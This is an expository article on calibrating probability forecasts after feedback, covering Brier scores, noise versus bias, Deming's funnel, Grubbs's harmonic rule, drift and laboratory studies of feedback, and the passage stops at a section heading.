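# Informal Self-Correction and Formal Recalibration in Forecasters Who Get Feedback

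## What a track record shows and two ways to act on it

A probability forecast attaches a number to a claim that nobody can yet check, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 20% chance that a government will fall before the end of the year. Meteorologists, economists, intelligence analysts and hobbyists make such forecasts, and researchers now ask language models for them too. Once the facts are known, the question resolves, usually to yes or no. The person who decides the resolution is not always neutral. Prieto reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) that staff at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy typically scored their own predictions. A forecaster who keeps a record of past probabilities and how each question resolved has a track record.

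A single forecast is hard to fault, because even a correct 70% forecast of rain is followed by a dry day three times in ten. A long record can reveal a habit, such as giving a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time. The forecaster can then adjust later forecasts by feel or with a formula fitted to past errors. Either method can improve the forecasts or make them worse.

### An invented record

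Suppose a forecaster has answered 100 yes-or-no questions about politics and the economy, all of which have resolved. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that she used only five probabilities, twenty times each.

| Probability she stated | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
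| 95% | 20 | 17 | 85% |

In the classic definition, which Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) quote in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, a judge is calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of true propositions among those given a particular probability equals that probability. This forecaster gave 80% to 20 events, and 14 of them happened. If she were calibrated, we would expect about 16. Chance will sometimes produce a gap of this size, but if the gap is real, she is overconfident, meaning that her probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify.

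Overconfidence in this sense is unrelated to optimism. She was also overconfident in the 10% row, where 15% of the events happened, and the correction there would be upwards. If 18 of the 20 events in the 80% row had happened, she would have been underconfident in that row, with probabilities too close to 50%.

A calibration curve shows the pattern. Kadane and Fischhoff describe making one by collecting many forecasts with known answers, grouping those with similar probabilities, calculating how often the events in each group happened, and plotting that frequency against the average stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. This forecaster's curve has the usual shape of overconfidence. It is too flat, starting above the diagonal, crossing it before the middle and ending below it.

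Such curves for real forecasters date back to at least 1950, when the meteorologist Glenn Brier tabulated 85 forecasts of rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had stated a probability of 80% or more, and Brier commented that the forecaster should "modify or adjust his scale".

The same article introduced what is now the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For the 80% row the sum takes three lines:

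- Fourteen events happened, and each costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which makes 0.56.
- Six did not happen, and each costs (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which makes 3.84.
- The total is 4.40, and dividing by 20 gives 0.22.

If she had said 70% on all twenty, the same sum would have come to 0.21. Over the whole record her score is 0.1935. (Brier himself added up the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and older papers report scores twice as large.)

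### Calibrated and uninformative

Half of the 100 events happened, so a colleague who had said 50% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts would not have shown which events were more likely. Forecasters can achieve calibration this way whenever they know the base rate, the overall frequency of that kind of event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one of the 100 becomes Pope, but anyone with some knowledge of the Church could make a more useful forecast.

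What the colleague lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Many authors call it resolution, which invites confusion with the resolving of a question. The Brier score responds to both qualities. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe it as a composite of three parts, and the invented record can be split accordingly:

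- The events themselves vary, and no forecaster can help that. With half of them happening, this part is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is exactly the colleague's score.
- Discrimination lowers the score by the average squared distance between the observed frequency in each row and the overall 50%. Here that is 0.062.
- Miscalibration raises the score by the average squared distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each row. Here that is 0.0055.

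The overconfident forecaster's score is therefore 0.25 − 0.062 + 0.0055 = 0.1935, comfortably better than her calibrated colleague's. Correcting her probabilities could improve it by at most 0.0055, to the 0.188 she would have scored if she had known the observed frequencies in advance and stated those. A wildly overconfident forecaster has more to gain, but correcting the probabilities alone is unlikely to turn a poor forecaster into a good one.

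Calibration alone is also a poor measure of forecast quality. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under the usual measures of calibration error, a forecaster scores at least as well by ignoring what she knows and repeating the base rate as by giving honest, informed probabilities. Honest forecasts are spread over many groups, and chance leaves a small gap between the forecast and the observed frequency in each. A correction that pulled every forecast towards 50% would score very well on such a measure while discarding most of what the forecaster knew.

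A forecaster's Brier score can improve from one year to the next just because the questions got easier, even if the forecaster learned nothing. Someone who always states the correct base rate can expect a score of 0.25 on questions where half of the events happen, and a better score of 0.0475 where one in twenty does.

### Two kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback is information about what happened or which answer was right, such as that the government fell or that inflation was 3.1%. Performance feedback compares a forecaster's stated confidence with her accuracy over many forecasts. It might show, for example, that when she says 80%, the event happens 70% of the time. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, gave people one or the other to see whether the type of feedback mattered.

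Performance feedback might help a forecaster more than outcome feedback alone, because it does the counting for her. In the 80% row she should expect four failures, but she gets six, perhaps spread over a year and mixed with eighty other results. Two extra failures are easy to miss, and easy to explain away one at a time. Prieto describes a dashboard at Open Philanthropy on which staff could see their own calibration curve, with a bar around each point to show how far it might be off by chance.

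Authors do not use these labels consistently. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, count being told "right" or "wrong" as performance feedback. It fits better under outcome feedback, because it does not show whether the person's confidence was justified. Stone and Opel add environmental feedback, meaning information about the subject matter, such as that a high fever goes with pneumonia. This can help a doctor tell cases apart, but not judge how sure she should be.

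### Adjusting by feel and adjusting by rule

Informal self-correction is whatever the forecaster does on her own after seeing past results. After noticing the 14 out of 20, she might write 75% or 70% the next time she feels 80% sure, or she might keep the number and spend longer looking for reasons she could be wrong. She might also forget about the result after a while. *One's Future Behavior as a Domain of Calibration* describes one blogger's practice in unusually precise terms. Every Monday, the blogger compares how many of last week's tasks got done with the number expected and reviews the calibration of the latest 250 predictions. The blogger then lists 20 to 50 tasks for the week and gives each a probability of getting done, making slight adjustments "intuitively as opposed to following some formal mathematical process".

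Formal recalibration adjusts forecasts with a fixed rule. If 14 of 20 events forecast at 80% happened, the crudest rule would be to replace every 80% with 70%. A more practical rule is a recalibration map, a smooth function that covers the whole range from 0% to 100%. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, stress that the forecaster need not take part. An investor who thinks her advisers are systematically biased can transform their probabilities before acting on them, without telling the advisers. She can base the strength of the correction on earlier experience or expert advice, or estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes.

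Some corrections fall between the informal and the formal. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments and forecasts*, a text on Open Philanthropy's methods, suggests that people who find they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure might report 65% whenever they have that feeling. The rule is numerical, but the forecaster applies it to a feeling, and nobody can check whether this month's feeling of 80% is the same as last month's.

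Correcting informally lets the forecaster use knowledge of each case that a rule does not contain. If her six failures were all about elections, for example, she may be right to leave her 80% on interest rates unchanged. A formal rule treats every 80% forecast alike, but anyone can inspect it, test it on old forecasts and apply it in exactly the same way next year.

Kadane and Fischhoff proved a limit on rules of this sort. If a rule depends only on the stated number and turns every 80% into 70%, it must also turn every 20% into 30%, because an 80% chance that something happens is a 20% chance that it does not. In an election with five evenly matched candidates, the rule would raise each candidate's chance from 20% to 30%, for a total of 150%. In general, if the original and corrected forecasts must both obey the laws of probability, the only rule that depends on the number alone is the one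 that changes nothing. One way out is to let the rule depend on the event, so that a weather forecaster who predicts too much rain lowers "rain" and raises "no rain". Another is to accept that the numbers people state often break the laws of probability to begin with. People can use such rules on separate yes-or-no questions without noticing the contradiction, because it does not appear there.

### Overshoot

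A correction overshoots when it is so large that it creates the opposite bias. If events in the 80% row really happen 70% of the time and the forecaster lowers those forecasts to 60%, she is as far off as before but is now underconfident.

The blogger Scott Alexander grades his own predictions every year, and his record shows how easily a correction based on one year's results could make forecasts worse. In Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*, he counted 14 right and 8 wrong (64%) among the predictions he had made at 80%. A year later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, he counted 20 right and 3 wrong (87%) at the same level. If he had lowered every 80% to 64% after the first list, he would have been off by 23 points in the second year instead of 7. After the second list, he saw no consistent pattern in his errors and decided not to change much.

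The word also covers a correction that adds more error than it removes, even if the bias disappears. Suppose the forecaster reacts to the 14 out of 20 by becoming erratic. Where she used to say 80%, she now says 55% half the time and 85% the other half, for no good reason. Her average forecast is 70%, which is right, but her expected Brier score on these questions rises from 0.22 to about 0.23 because each forecast is now 15 points off instead of 10.

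In an experiment by Niu and Harvey, feedback reduced the bias in people's inflation forecasts but increased their random scatter, so the overall error was no lower. Participants forecast inflation in 20 countries, and some learned the true figures during the first half of the task. Those who did overestimated inflation by 0.22 points on average, compared with 0.38 for those who never learned them. But their random scatter was 0.78 points, compared with 0.68 without feedback, and the overall error was 0.88 in both groups.

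### What can change after the record ends

Every correction assumes that the future will resemble the record, which it may not. By his own estimate, Alexander was 4% underconfident in 2019, a fairly normal year, and about 10% overconfident in 2020. He blamed most of his 2020 mistakes on two surprises, one of which was that the COVID lockdowns lasted much longer than he had expected. He wondered whether the difference between the two years might be appropriate, since someone who allows properly for rare strange years will look a little too cautious in ordinary ones.

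The questions can also change. Kadane and Fischhoff point out that people answering two-choice general-knowledge questions tend to be overconfident on hard sets, where they get about 60% right, and underconfident on easy ones, where they get about 80% right. A rule fitted to a hard set would lower confidence on an easy set, where it should raise it. They conclude that anyone who recalibrates has to match the conditions that produced the record.

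The forecaster can also change, perhaps by learning from the same record that the rule-maker used. If she now says 70% where she used to say 80%, and an editor applies a rule fitted to her old errors, the forecast is corrected twice. Language models can change more abruptly, since a company may replace one model with another overnight. A bias that changes over time for any of these reasons is called drift.

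The evidence on the two corrections starts with arithmetic, which can show how much of a gap like 14 out of 20 is worth correcting. Laboratory studies come next. They can isolate the effect of feedback, but usually on questions that nobody outside the laboratory cares about. Tournaments and professional records cover questions that people do care about. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2016) found overconfidence of only about 3% among thousands of forecasters over three years, but people in such settings improve for several reasons at once, so the effect of feedback is hard to isolate. Next are tests of recalibration formulas, first on human forecasts and then on those of language models, followed by experiments in which models see their own record. Forecasting services that keep refitting their corrections provide evidence on drift. The last case,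 still unfinished, is that of the people who forecast progress in AI and had expected it to be slower than it was.

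## How much of a past error to correct: the arithmetic of noise and drift

The hypothetical forecaster gave an 80% chance to 20 events, and 14 of them happened. Whether she should change anything depends partly on how often a calibrated forecaster would get the same result by luck.

### What 20 forecasts can show

If 20 independent events each have an 80% chance, 16 will happen on average, but the number varies from one set of 20 to the next. The standard error measures how far an observed frequency typically strays from the true one. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true frequency and n is the number of forecasts. Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089, or about 9 points. If only 14 of the events happen, the gap is 10 points, barely more than one standard error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 14 or fewer happen about one time in five, and would be two or more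 events away from 16, in either direction, about 40% of the time.

Real overconfidence would also produce this result. Fourteen out of 20 is about 1.8 times as likely if the true frequency is 70% as if it is 80%. A forecaster who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 64% sure that she is overconfident, which is not a strong reason to rewrite her forecasts.

Statisticians often require a gap of two standard errors before they stop attributing it to chance. For a gap of 10 points at the 80% level, that takes 64 forecasts, because 2 × √(0.16/64) = 0.10. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so a 5-point gap takes four times as many, or 256. A 3-point gap, about the size of the overconfidence in the geopolitical competition, takes roughly 700. These numbers are still too low to detect a gap reliably. If a forecaster's 80% events really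 happen 70% of the time, a set of 64 will show a gap of less than 10 points about half the time. She would need around 140 forecasts to have four chances in five of noticing the problem.

The calculations above assume that the events are independent. If several of the 20 questions were about the same election, one surprise could make those forecasts wrong together. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between every pair of outcomes, 20 forecasts provide only as much information as 7 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 9 points to 15.

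A forecaster can show the uncertainty on the calibration curve. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars, which mark how far the observed frequencies would stray by chance if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. For 20 forecasts at 80%, the bar would run from about 65% to 95%, and her 70% is well inside it. The curve also depends on how she groups her forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, avoid choosing groups by fitting a curve whose only constraint is that it never falls as the forecast rises. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) applied this method to four sets of solar-flare forecasts. Two of the curves stayed mostly inside the band expected by chance, while the other two showed that flares happened much more often than forecast.

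Researchers also have trouble telling miscalibration from noise. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) measured how calibrated language models were after different amounts of reasoning, with 40 to 50 usable answers for each amount. With a medium amount, the calibration error, meaning the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.050, but it typically varied by 0.049 from one run to another. The paper therefore does not distinguish it from the 0.044 measured with no reasoning. Even large samples can fail to reveal a small miscalibration. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) simulated estimates of averages, rather than yes-or-no probabilities. In samples of 50,000 cases, a standard test detected a small miscalibration only about 60% of the time.

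### Pooling the rows, and picking the worst one

The forecaster can pool the 80% row with the others. She first restates every forecast below 50% as a forecast against the event, so that 10% for it becomes 90% against it. Leaving out the 50% row, she then has 80 forecasts with an average confidence of 83.75%, of which 61, or 76.25%, came true. The gap is 7.5 points, or nearly two standard errors of about 4 points each. That is better evidence of overconfidence than any single row provides, but it gives little indication of which probabilities need the most correction.

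The direction of the gaps is more worrying than their size. Her miscalibration added 0.0055 to her Brier score. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used the same five probabilities twenty times each would appear to have a miscalibration of 0.0076 on average, because chance leaves a gap in every row and squared gaps can't cancel out. But all four rows other than 50% err towards overconfidence, which looks suspicious.

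With five rows like these, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about an 89% chance of being at least 10 points off in one or more of them. The worst row in a record is usually the worst partly because of a real bias and partly because of bad luck. The luck does not carry over to the next batch of forecasts, so the gap in that row will tend to shrink even if the forecaster changes nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. A forecaster who corrects her worst row will therefore probably see an improvement and may give the correction too much credit.

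Scott Alexander's success rate on his 80% predictions rose by 23 points from one year to the next, which is about two standard errors. Over both years he was right on 34 of 45, or 76%, which is within one standard error of 80%.

### Correcting a numerical forecast

The arithmetic of correction is easiest with forecasts of a quantity, such as a shop's monthly sales. Suppose each of an analyst's errors (forecast minus actual sales) is the sum of a constant bias b and a chance part with mean zero and variance s². If she doesn't correct her forecasts, her mean squared error is b² + s².

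The obvious correction is to subtract last month's error from this month's forecast. This cancels the bias, which is in both forecasts, but it also carries the chance part of last month's error into the new forecast. Together with this month's own chance error, that makes the mean squared error s² + s² = 2s².

She can do better by subtracting the average of her last n errors. This still cancels the bias, and averaging reduces the variance of the chance part to s²/n, so her mean squared error is s² + s²/n. That is lower than the b² + s² she would get without any correction only if b² is greater than s²/n, which means the bias must be larger than the standard error of the average she uses to estimate it.

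Nor does she have to subtract the whole average. If she subtracts a fraction f of it, a bias of (1 − f)b remains, and the correction adds noise with variance f²s²/n. The mean squared error is:

s² + (1 − f)²b² + f²s²/n

A larger f reduces the middle term and increases the last one. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction:

f = b² / (b² + s²/n)

If the bias is large compared with the uncertainty about it, f is close to 1 and she should correct nearly all of the past error. If the bias is small or the record is short, f is close to 0. If there is no bias, any correction makes the forecasts worse.

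Suppose the analyst measures sales in thousands of units, her bias is 1 (she forecasts too high) and the chance part has a standard deviation of 2. Uncorrected, her mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. If last month's forecast was 5 too high, 4 of that was bad luck. Subtracting all 5 would leave her next forecast 4 too low on average, an overshoot four times the size of the original bias. The results for longer records are:

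| Past errors averaged | Error after subtracting the whole average | Best fraction to subtract | Error after subtracting that fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 16 | 4.25 | 80% | 4.2 |
| 64 | 4.06 | 94% | 4.06 |

Fully correcting for a single past error raises the error from 5 to 8, while subtracting only a fifth of that past error would lower it slightly. With four past errors, a full correction leaves the error at 5. No correction can bring it below 4, because chance variation accounts for that much.

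The same rule works for yes-or-no forecasts. The mean squared error is then the Brier score, the bias is the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency p, and s² is p(1 − p). Suppose the events that the first forecaster calls 80% happen 70% of the time. Then b² is 0.01, s² is 0.21, and her expected score without a correction is 0.22. A full correction would replace 80% with the frequency she observed in 20 forecasts, and her expected score would be 0.21 + 0.21/20 = 0.2205. So even with a real bias of 10 points, 20 forecasts are not quite enough for a full correction to improve her score on average. Correcting about half of the observed gap is best and gives an expected score of 0.215.

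### Choosing the fraction without knowing the bias

The formula for f contains the true bias, which the forecaster doesn't know but can estimate. The square of the average past error overstates b² by s²/n on average, so she can subtract s²/n from it. In the 80% row, the squared gap is 100 (in squared points) and the squared standard error is 80, which leaves 20. She should therefore correct only 20/100 of the 10-point gap, or 2 points, and say 78%. For the pooled record, the squared gap is 56 and the squared standard error is 16, which leaves 40, or about 70% of 56, so she should reduce her confidence by about 5 points on average. These estimates are themselves noisy, but they lead to a rough rule that a full correction is likely to help only if the average past error is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero. The 80% row is at 1.1 and the pooled record is at 1.9.

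She could instead estimate b² from other forecasters' errors. If forecasters like her are typically about 5 points off at this level, in either direction, b² is about 25, and the fraction to correct after 20 forecasts is 25/(25 + 80), or 24%. She would again correct by about 2 points.

It will take her a long time to find out whether the correction helped. If the true frequency is 70%, saying 70% beats saying 80% by an average of 0.01 on the Brier score, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. She would need around 340 questions before the advantage reached two standard errors. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* uses simulated forecasting tournaments to study how many questions it takes to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. It warns that even a perfect oracle will sometimes look bad by chance.

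### Deming's funnel

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who became famous for his work on quality control, had a demonstration of what happens when people correct noise. As Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, describe it, someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target on it. The marble rolls a little in a random direction before it stops. The person marks the spot and decides where to put the funnel for the next drop, following one of four rules:

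1. Leave the funnel over the target.
2. Move the funnel from its current position by the opposite of the last miss. If the marble stopped two inches to the right, move the funnel two inches to the left.
3. Go back to the target first, then move by the opposite of the last miss.
4. Put the funnel over the spot where the marble last stopped.

Rule 1 gives the smallest scatter. Rule 2 gives twice the variance, for the same reason that subtracting the analyst's last error gave 2s². The funnel was aimed correctly, so there was no bias to remove, and each adjustment carried the last random roll into the next drop. Rules 3 and 4 are unstable because the variance grows with each drop. After 25 drops, the marble typically stops five times as far from the target as under Rule 1. Under Rule 3 it also swings from one side to the other.

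Deming, who credited the idea to his fellow statistician Lloyd Nelson, wanted the experiment to show the "unbelievable losses from over adjustment" (quoted in Olsen, 2007, *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*). He called this kind of adjustment tampering. Georgantzas and Orsini give the example of a conference-room thermostat. Someone comes in from the hallway, feels hot and turns it down, and someone else comes in later, feels cold and turns it up, so the temperature varies more than if nobody had touched it.

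Olsen teaches the lesson to business students with a toy dart gun. A volunteer shoots at a vertical line on the blackboard, and Olsen asks the class where to aim next. At least some students say to aim left if the dart went right, and usually someone who has done rifle shooting disagrees. The Deming Institute ran a version with a catapult and a target 80 inches away. Its account, *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, reports that the distances varied most when the volunteers adjusted the catapult as they thought necessary. These are classroom demonstrations, not controlled measurements of how people respond to error.

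A forecaster can easily follow Rule 3 by mistake. Suppose the analyst makes a fresh forecast each month and subtracts last month's error. If she measures that error on the forecast she published, which she had already corrected, she is following Rule 3, and her errors will swing more and more widely. If she measures it on her uncorrected forecast instead, she is following Rule 2 and gets the stable 2s². Anyone who corrects forecasts therefore needs to keep the original numbers as well as the corrected ones.

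### Grubbs's rule

The funnel starts in the right place, but a newly set up machine often does not, and leaving it unadjusted would then be the worse mistake. Frank Grubbs, whose work Deming cited for the best way to converge on a target, studied this problem in 1954. His solution, often called the harmonic rule, is to correct all of the first miss, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on.

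*On Improving the Chance of Hitting the Target* (1965) derives the same rule for shooting, based on an analysis by A. Radcliffe and T. H. Haynes of the Applied Physics Laboratory. The paper notes with surprise that no earlier statement of the idea was found, so Grubbs's work was apparently overlooked. After one shot, the best estimate of the gunner's aiming error is the miss itself, so the gunner should correct all of it. After two shots, the best estimate is the average of where both would have landed without any correction. Since the gunner has already made the first correction, the second should be half of the second miss. By the same reasoning, the correction after shot i should be 1/i of that shot's miss.

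Suppose a machine cuts rods, and we measure the misses in hundredths of a millimetre. The first rod is 6 too long, so the operator lowers the setting by 6. The second is 2 too short, so the operator raises it by 1. The third is 3 too long, so the operator lowers it by 1. The total adjustment is now −6. Without adjustments, the three rods would have been 6, 4 and 8 too long, an average of 6. The harmonic rule therefore subtracts the average of all past unadjusted errors, using only the last miss and the number of rods so far to make each adjustment.

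The 1965 article gives the variance of the nth shot as the variance of a single shot plus the variance of the average of the n − 1 earlier misses. If the gunner adds no random error of his own, this matches the analyst's s²(1 + 1/n), with n − 1 past errors instead of n. The article suggests that good marksmen may already follow something close to the rule by intuition. According to *The Harmonic Rule for Process Setup Adjustment with Quadratic Loss* (Trietsch, 1998), Grubbs proved that the rule minimizes the expected squared error at every step. This holds if nothing is known in advance about the size of the bias.

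Grubbs extended his rule to machines whose setup errors have a known variance, v. The extended rule corrects less at first, removing a fraction 1/(i + s²/v) of the ith miss. With the analyst's figures (s² = 4 and v = 1), she would correct a fifth of the first miss, a sixth of the second, and a seventh of the third. After n misses, the total correction is the same as subtracting the best fraction of the average error, b²/(b² + s²/n), with v in place of b². *A unifying view of some process adjustment methods* (2003) shows that both of Grubbs's rules are special cases of a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as noisy measurements arrive.

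The harmonic rule's corrections get smaller because it assumes that the bias never changes again. After 100 misses, it corrects only 1% of the next one. *Small sample performance of some statistical setup adjustment methods* (2003) tests the rule with no further shifts after setup and finds that it works well in a variety of circumstances over short production runs.

### When the bias drifts

Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that the funnel misrepresents many real processes. He argued that conditions like the funnel's do not often occur in industries that run continuously, where active adjustment has worked very well for decades. Each roll of the marble is independent, but many industrial processes drift, so one error helps predict the next. The same could be true of forecasters, whose bias may change with the questions or over time.

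Suppose the bias follows a random walk, taking a small random step with mean zero and variance t² before every forecast. The forecaster corrects by subtracting the average of her last n errors. That average can now be wrong because of noise, which contributes s²/n as before, and because the bias has changed since those errors were made.

The lag contributes about t²n/3. The latest step in the bias is missing from every error in the window, a step halfway back is missing from about half of them, and the oldest step is missing from only a few. The squares of those shares average about one third, and there are n steps. As the window gets longer, the noise falls and the lag grows. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

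n = √3 × s/t

If the chance error has a standard deviation of 1 and the bias moves by 0.1 at a typical step, the best window is about 17 past errors. The table shows how much the correction adds to the unavoidable error of 1 at different lengths:

| Past errors in the window | Added by noise | Added by lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
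| 17 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

A window of one error, which is Rule 2 of the funnel experiment, is almost entirely noise. A window of 100 has hardly any noise, but much of it reflects a bias that no longer exists. Any window between 10 and 30 errors does nearly as well as the best one, which helps because nobody knows s and t exactly.

A long window does the most damage after a sudden change. Suppose a forecaster has been too high by 1 for a long time. She notices and corrects for it, but an editor keeps subtracting the average of her last 100 errors. Ten forecasts later, the editor is still subtracting about 0.9. With a window of 17, the correction would be down to about 0.4, and with a window of 5 it would be zero.

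A related method adds a fixed fraction of each new miss to the existing correction, so old errors fade gradually instead of dropping out all at once. With s = 1 and t = 0.1, the best fraction is a little under a tenth, and the correction adds about 0.105 to the error, slightly less than with the best window. Under the harmonic rule, the fraction would reach a tenth at the tenth miss and keep shrinking, but with drift it should stop shrinking at about that point.

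Probability forecasts need long windows. At the 80% level, s is about 0.4. If the true gap typically moves by one percentage point from one forecast to the next, the best window is about 69 forecasts. A forecaster who makes 20 forecasts a year at that level would need more than three years to fill it. Her estimate of the current gap would still typically be off by about 7 points, so a full correction would help only if the gap was larger than that. She could do better by pooling forecasts across confidence levels or forecasters, but only if their biases move together.

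### Where real forecasters depart from the model

The calculation for drift assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. But many questions take months or years to resolve, and the bias keeps drifting in the meantime. If a forecaster makes 50 more forecasts before she learns an outcome, then with s = 1 and t = 0.1 the delay adds 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the error. That is four times the error that the correction adds with the best window and no delay, and changing the window would do little to reduce the error from the delay.

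The model also gives every forecast the same bias and the same amount of noise. If a forecaster is overconfident about elections and underconfident about interest rates, her average error may be close to zero, and a correction based on it will help with neither. Splitting the record by topic would solve that problem but leave fewer forecasts for each estimate. A random walk also poorly describes what happens when a company replaces a language model. The bias may then jump in one step, and the old record describes a different forecaster. The best window might include only the new language model's forecasts.

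Finally, the analyst in the examples subtracts exactly the number she intends to, but a person who adjusts by feel may correct by 3 points one day and 8 the next. If this inconsistency has a variance of h², a full correction helps only when b² is greater than s²/n + h². A formal rule avoids this inconsistency, but it still depends on the forecaster making her original judgments as she did before, and she may have changed them after seeing her record. The values of b, s, t and h for a real person or model have to be measured, and how much people adjust after feedback and how often they overshoot are questions for laboratory experiments.

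## Laboratory experiments on people given feedback

Researchers can separate the effect of feedback from the effect of easier questions by randomly choosing who gets feedback and then asking everyone the same questions. Most use quizzes, because the answers are available immediately and a participant can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon.

### Eleven sessions of 200 questions

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports what Stone and Opel call perhaps the most intensive study of performance feedback. Participants answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After every session, they each received a calibration curve, a Brier score and a measure of overconfidence, and spent five to ten minutes discussing them with the researchers. Calibration clearly improved, and nearly all of the gain came after the first session.

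Two hundred answers are enough to reveal a sizeable bias, because the standard error of the share of right answers is only about 3 points. A participant who was 10 points overconfident would therefore see a gap of about three standard errors on the first day. Later sessions could only confirm the bias, and there would be less of it left to remove.

About a third of the participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training began, and people who started out well calibrated did not improve. A second experiment showed the same pattern of learning. In both experiments, the skill carried over to some other kinds of task but not all.

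Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, object that the participants were only 12 acquaintances of the researchers, and that nobody gets such detailed statistics in everyday life. The second objection matters less for a forecaster who has a calibration dashboard. Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) had less success with similar feedback. Over four weeks, they gave people a detailed breakdown of their performance on the previous week's quiz and found no significant improvement in calibration.

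### Five misleading questions

Outcome feedback can also lower confidence, sometimes too far. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1987) gave participants five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Half of the participants learned the answers, and then everyone answered 30 more questions. According to Stone and Opel, the participants without feedback were overconfident on the 30 questions, while those with feedback showed a slight trend towards underconfidence. Pulford and Colman describe this as overcompensation. They add that confidence fell most among people who had believed they were doing well, and less among those who already knew that the questions were hard.

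Chance alone moves the share of right answers among five practice questions by about 20 points, so a statistician would make only a small correction based on them. The researchers had also chosen the five to mislead, which made them a poor guide to any ordinary set of questions. The overshoot was still small, perhaps because people discounted the practice questions, or perhaps because the shock happened to roughly match their usual overconfidence.

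Outcome feedback can also raise confidence. In Stankov and Crawford (1997), people became more overconfident after getting feedback on a vocabulary test. Stone and Opel suggest that these participants overestimated how well they were doing. In their view, the effect of feedback depends on how accurately it reflects people's performance. People given only the right answers have to judge their performance for themselves.

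### Hard questions, easy questions and apparent overshoot

Kadane and Fischhoff warned about overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Stone and Opel cite an estimate that people switch from one to the other when they get about 77% of the answers right.

Pulford and Colman measured the effect by asking 150 students questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit. Each student answered 20 questions that were all hard, all medium or all easy, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

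| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 28.5% | 21.0% | +7.5 |
| Medium | 48.0% | 57.5% | −9.5 |
| Easy | 67.6% | 79.0% | −11.4 |

Accuracy was 58 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, but confidence was only 39 points higher. The students could tell that some questions were harder than others, but their confidence changed only about two thirds as much as their accuracy.

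A change in difficulty between sets of questions can make a sensible correction look like an overshoot. Suppose a person feels 70% sure on average about one set of questions and gets 60% right, and feels 80% sure about another set and gets 80% right. After the first set, she learns that she was 10 points overconfident and lowers her confidence by that amount. If the next set is the easy one, she will say 70% and be right 80% of the time. She will seem to have overreacted, although her correction was right for the questions that prompted it. If the next set is harder than the first, the same correction will look too small. An experimenter can detect this effect by giving the same questions to a control group without feedback.

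Some of the hard-easy effect may come from how researchers measure it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that other researchers have paid too little attention to this. For example, on a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who gets every answer right can only err by being too cautious. Researchers also use accuracy twice, first to define difficulty and then to calculate overconfidence by subtracting it from confidence. If a group does badly on some questions by chance, those questions will look hard and the group will look overconfident. Pulford and Colman avoided part of this problem by using a separate group of 57 students to sort their questions by difficulty.

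Half of the students in this experiment heard the correct answer after each question, but this made no significant difference. In both groups, overconfidence on the hard questions was 13 to 18 points during the first ten questions and close to zero during the last ten. Pulford and Colman think that the students could tell they were doing badly without being told. The students with easy questions stayed 9 to 14 points underconfident throughout, even when they kept hearing that they were right. Pulford and Colman suggest that low confidence is safe because it protects a person's self-esteem after a failure and makes a success look better.

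### Calibration curves or a lecture on art

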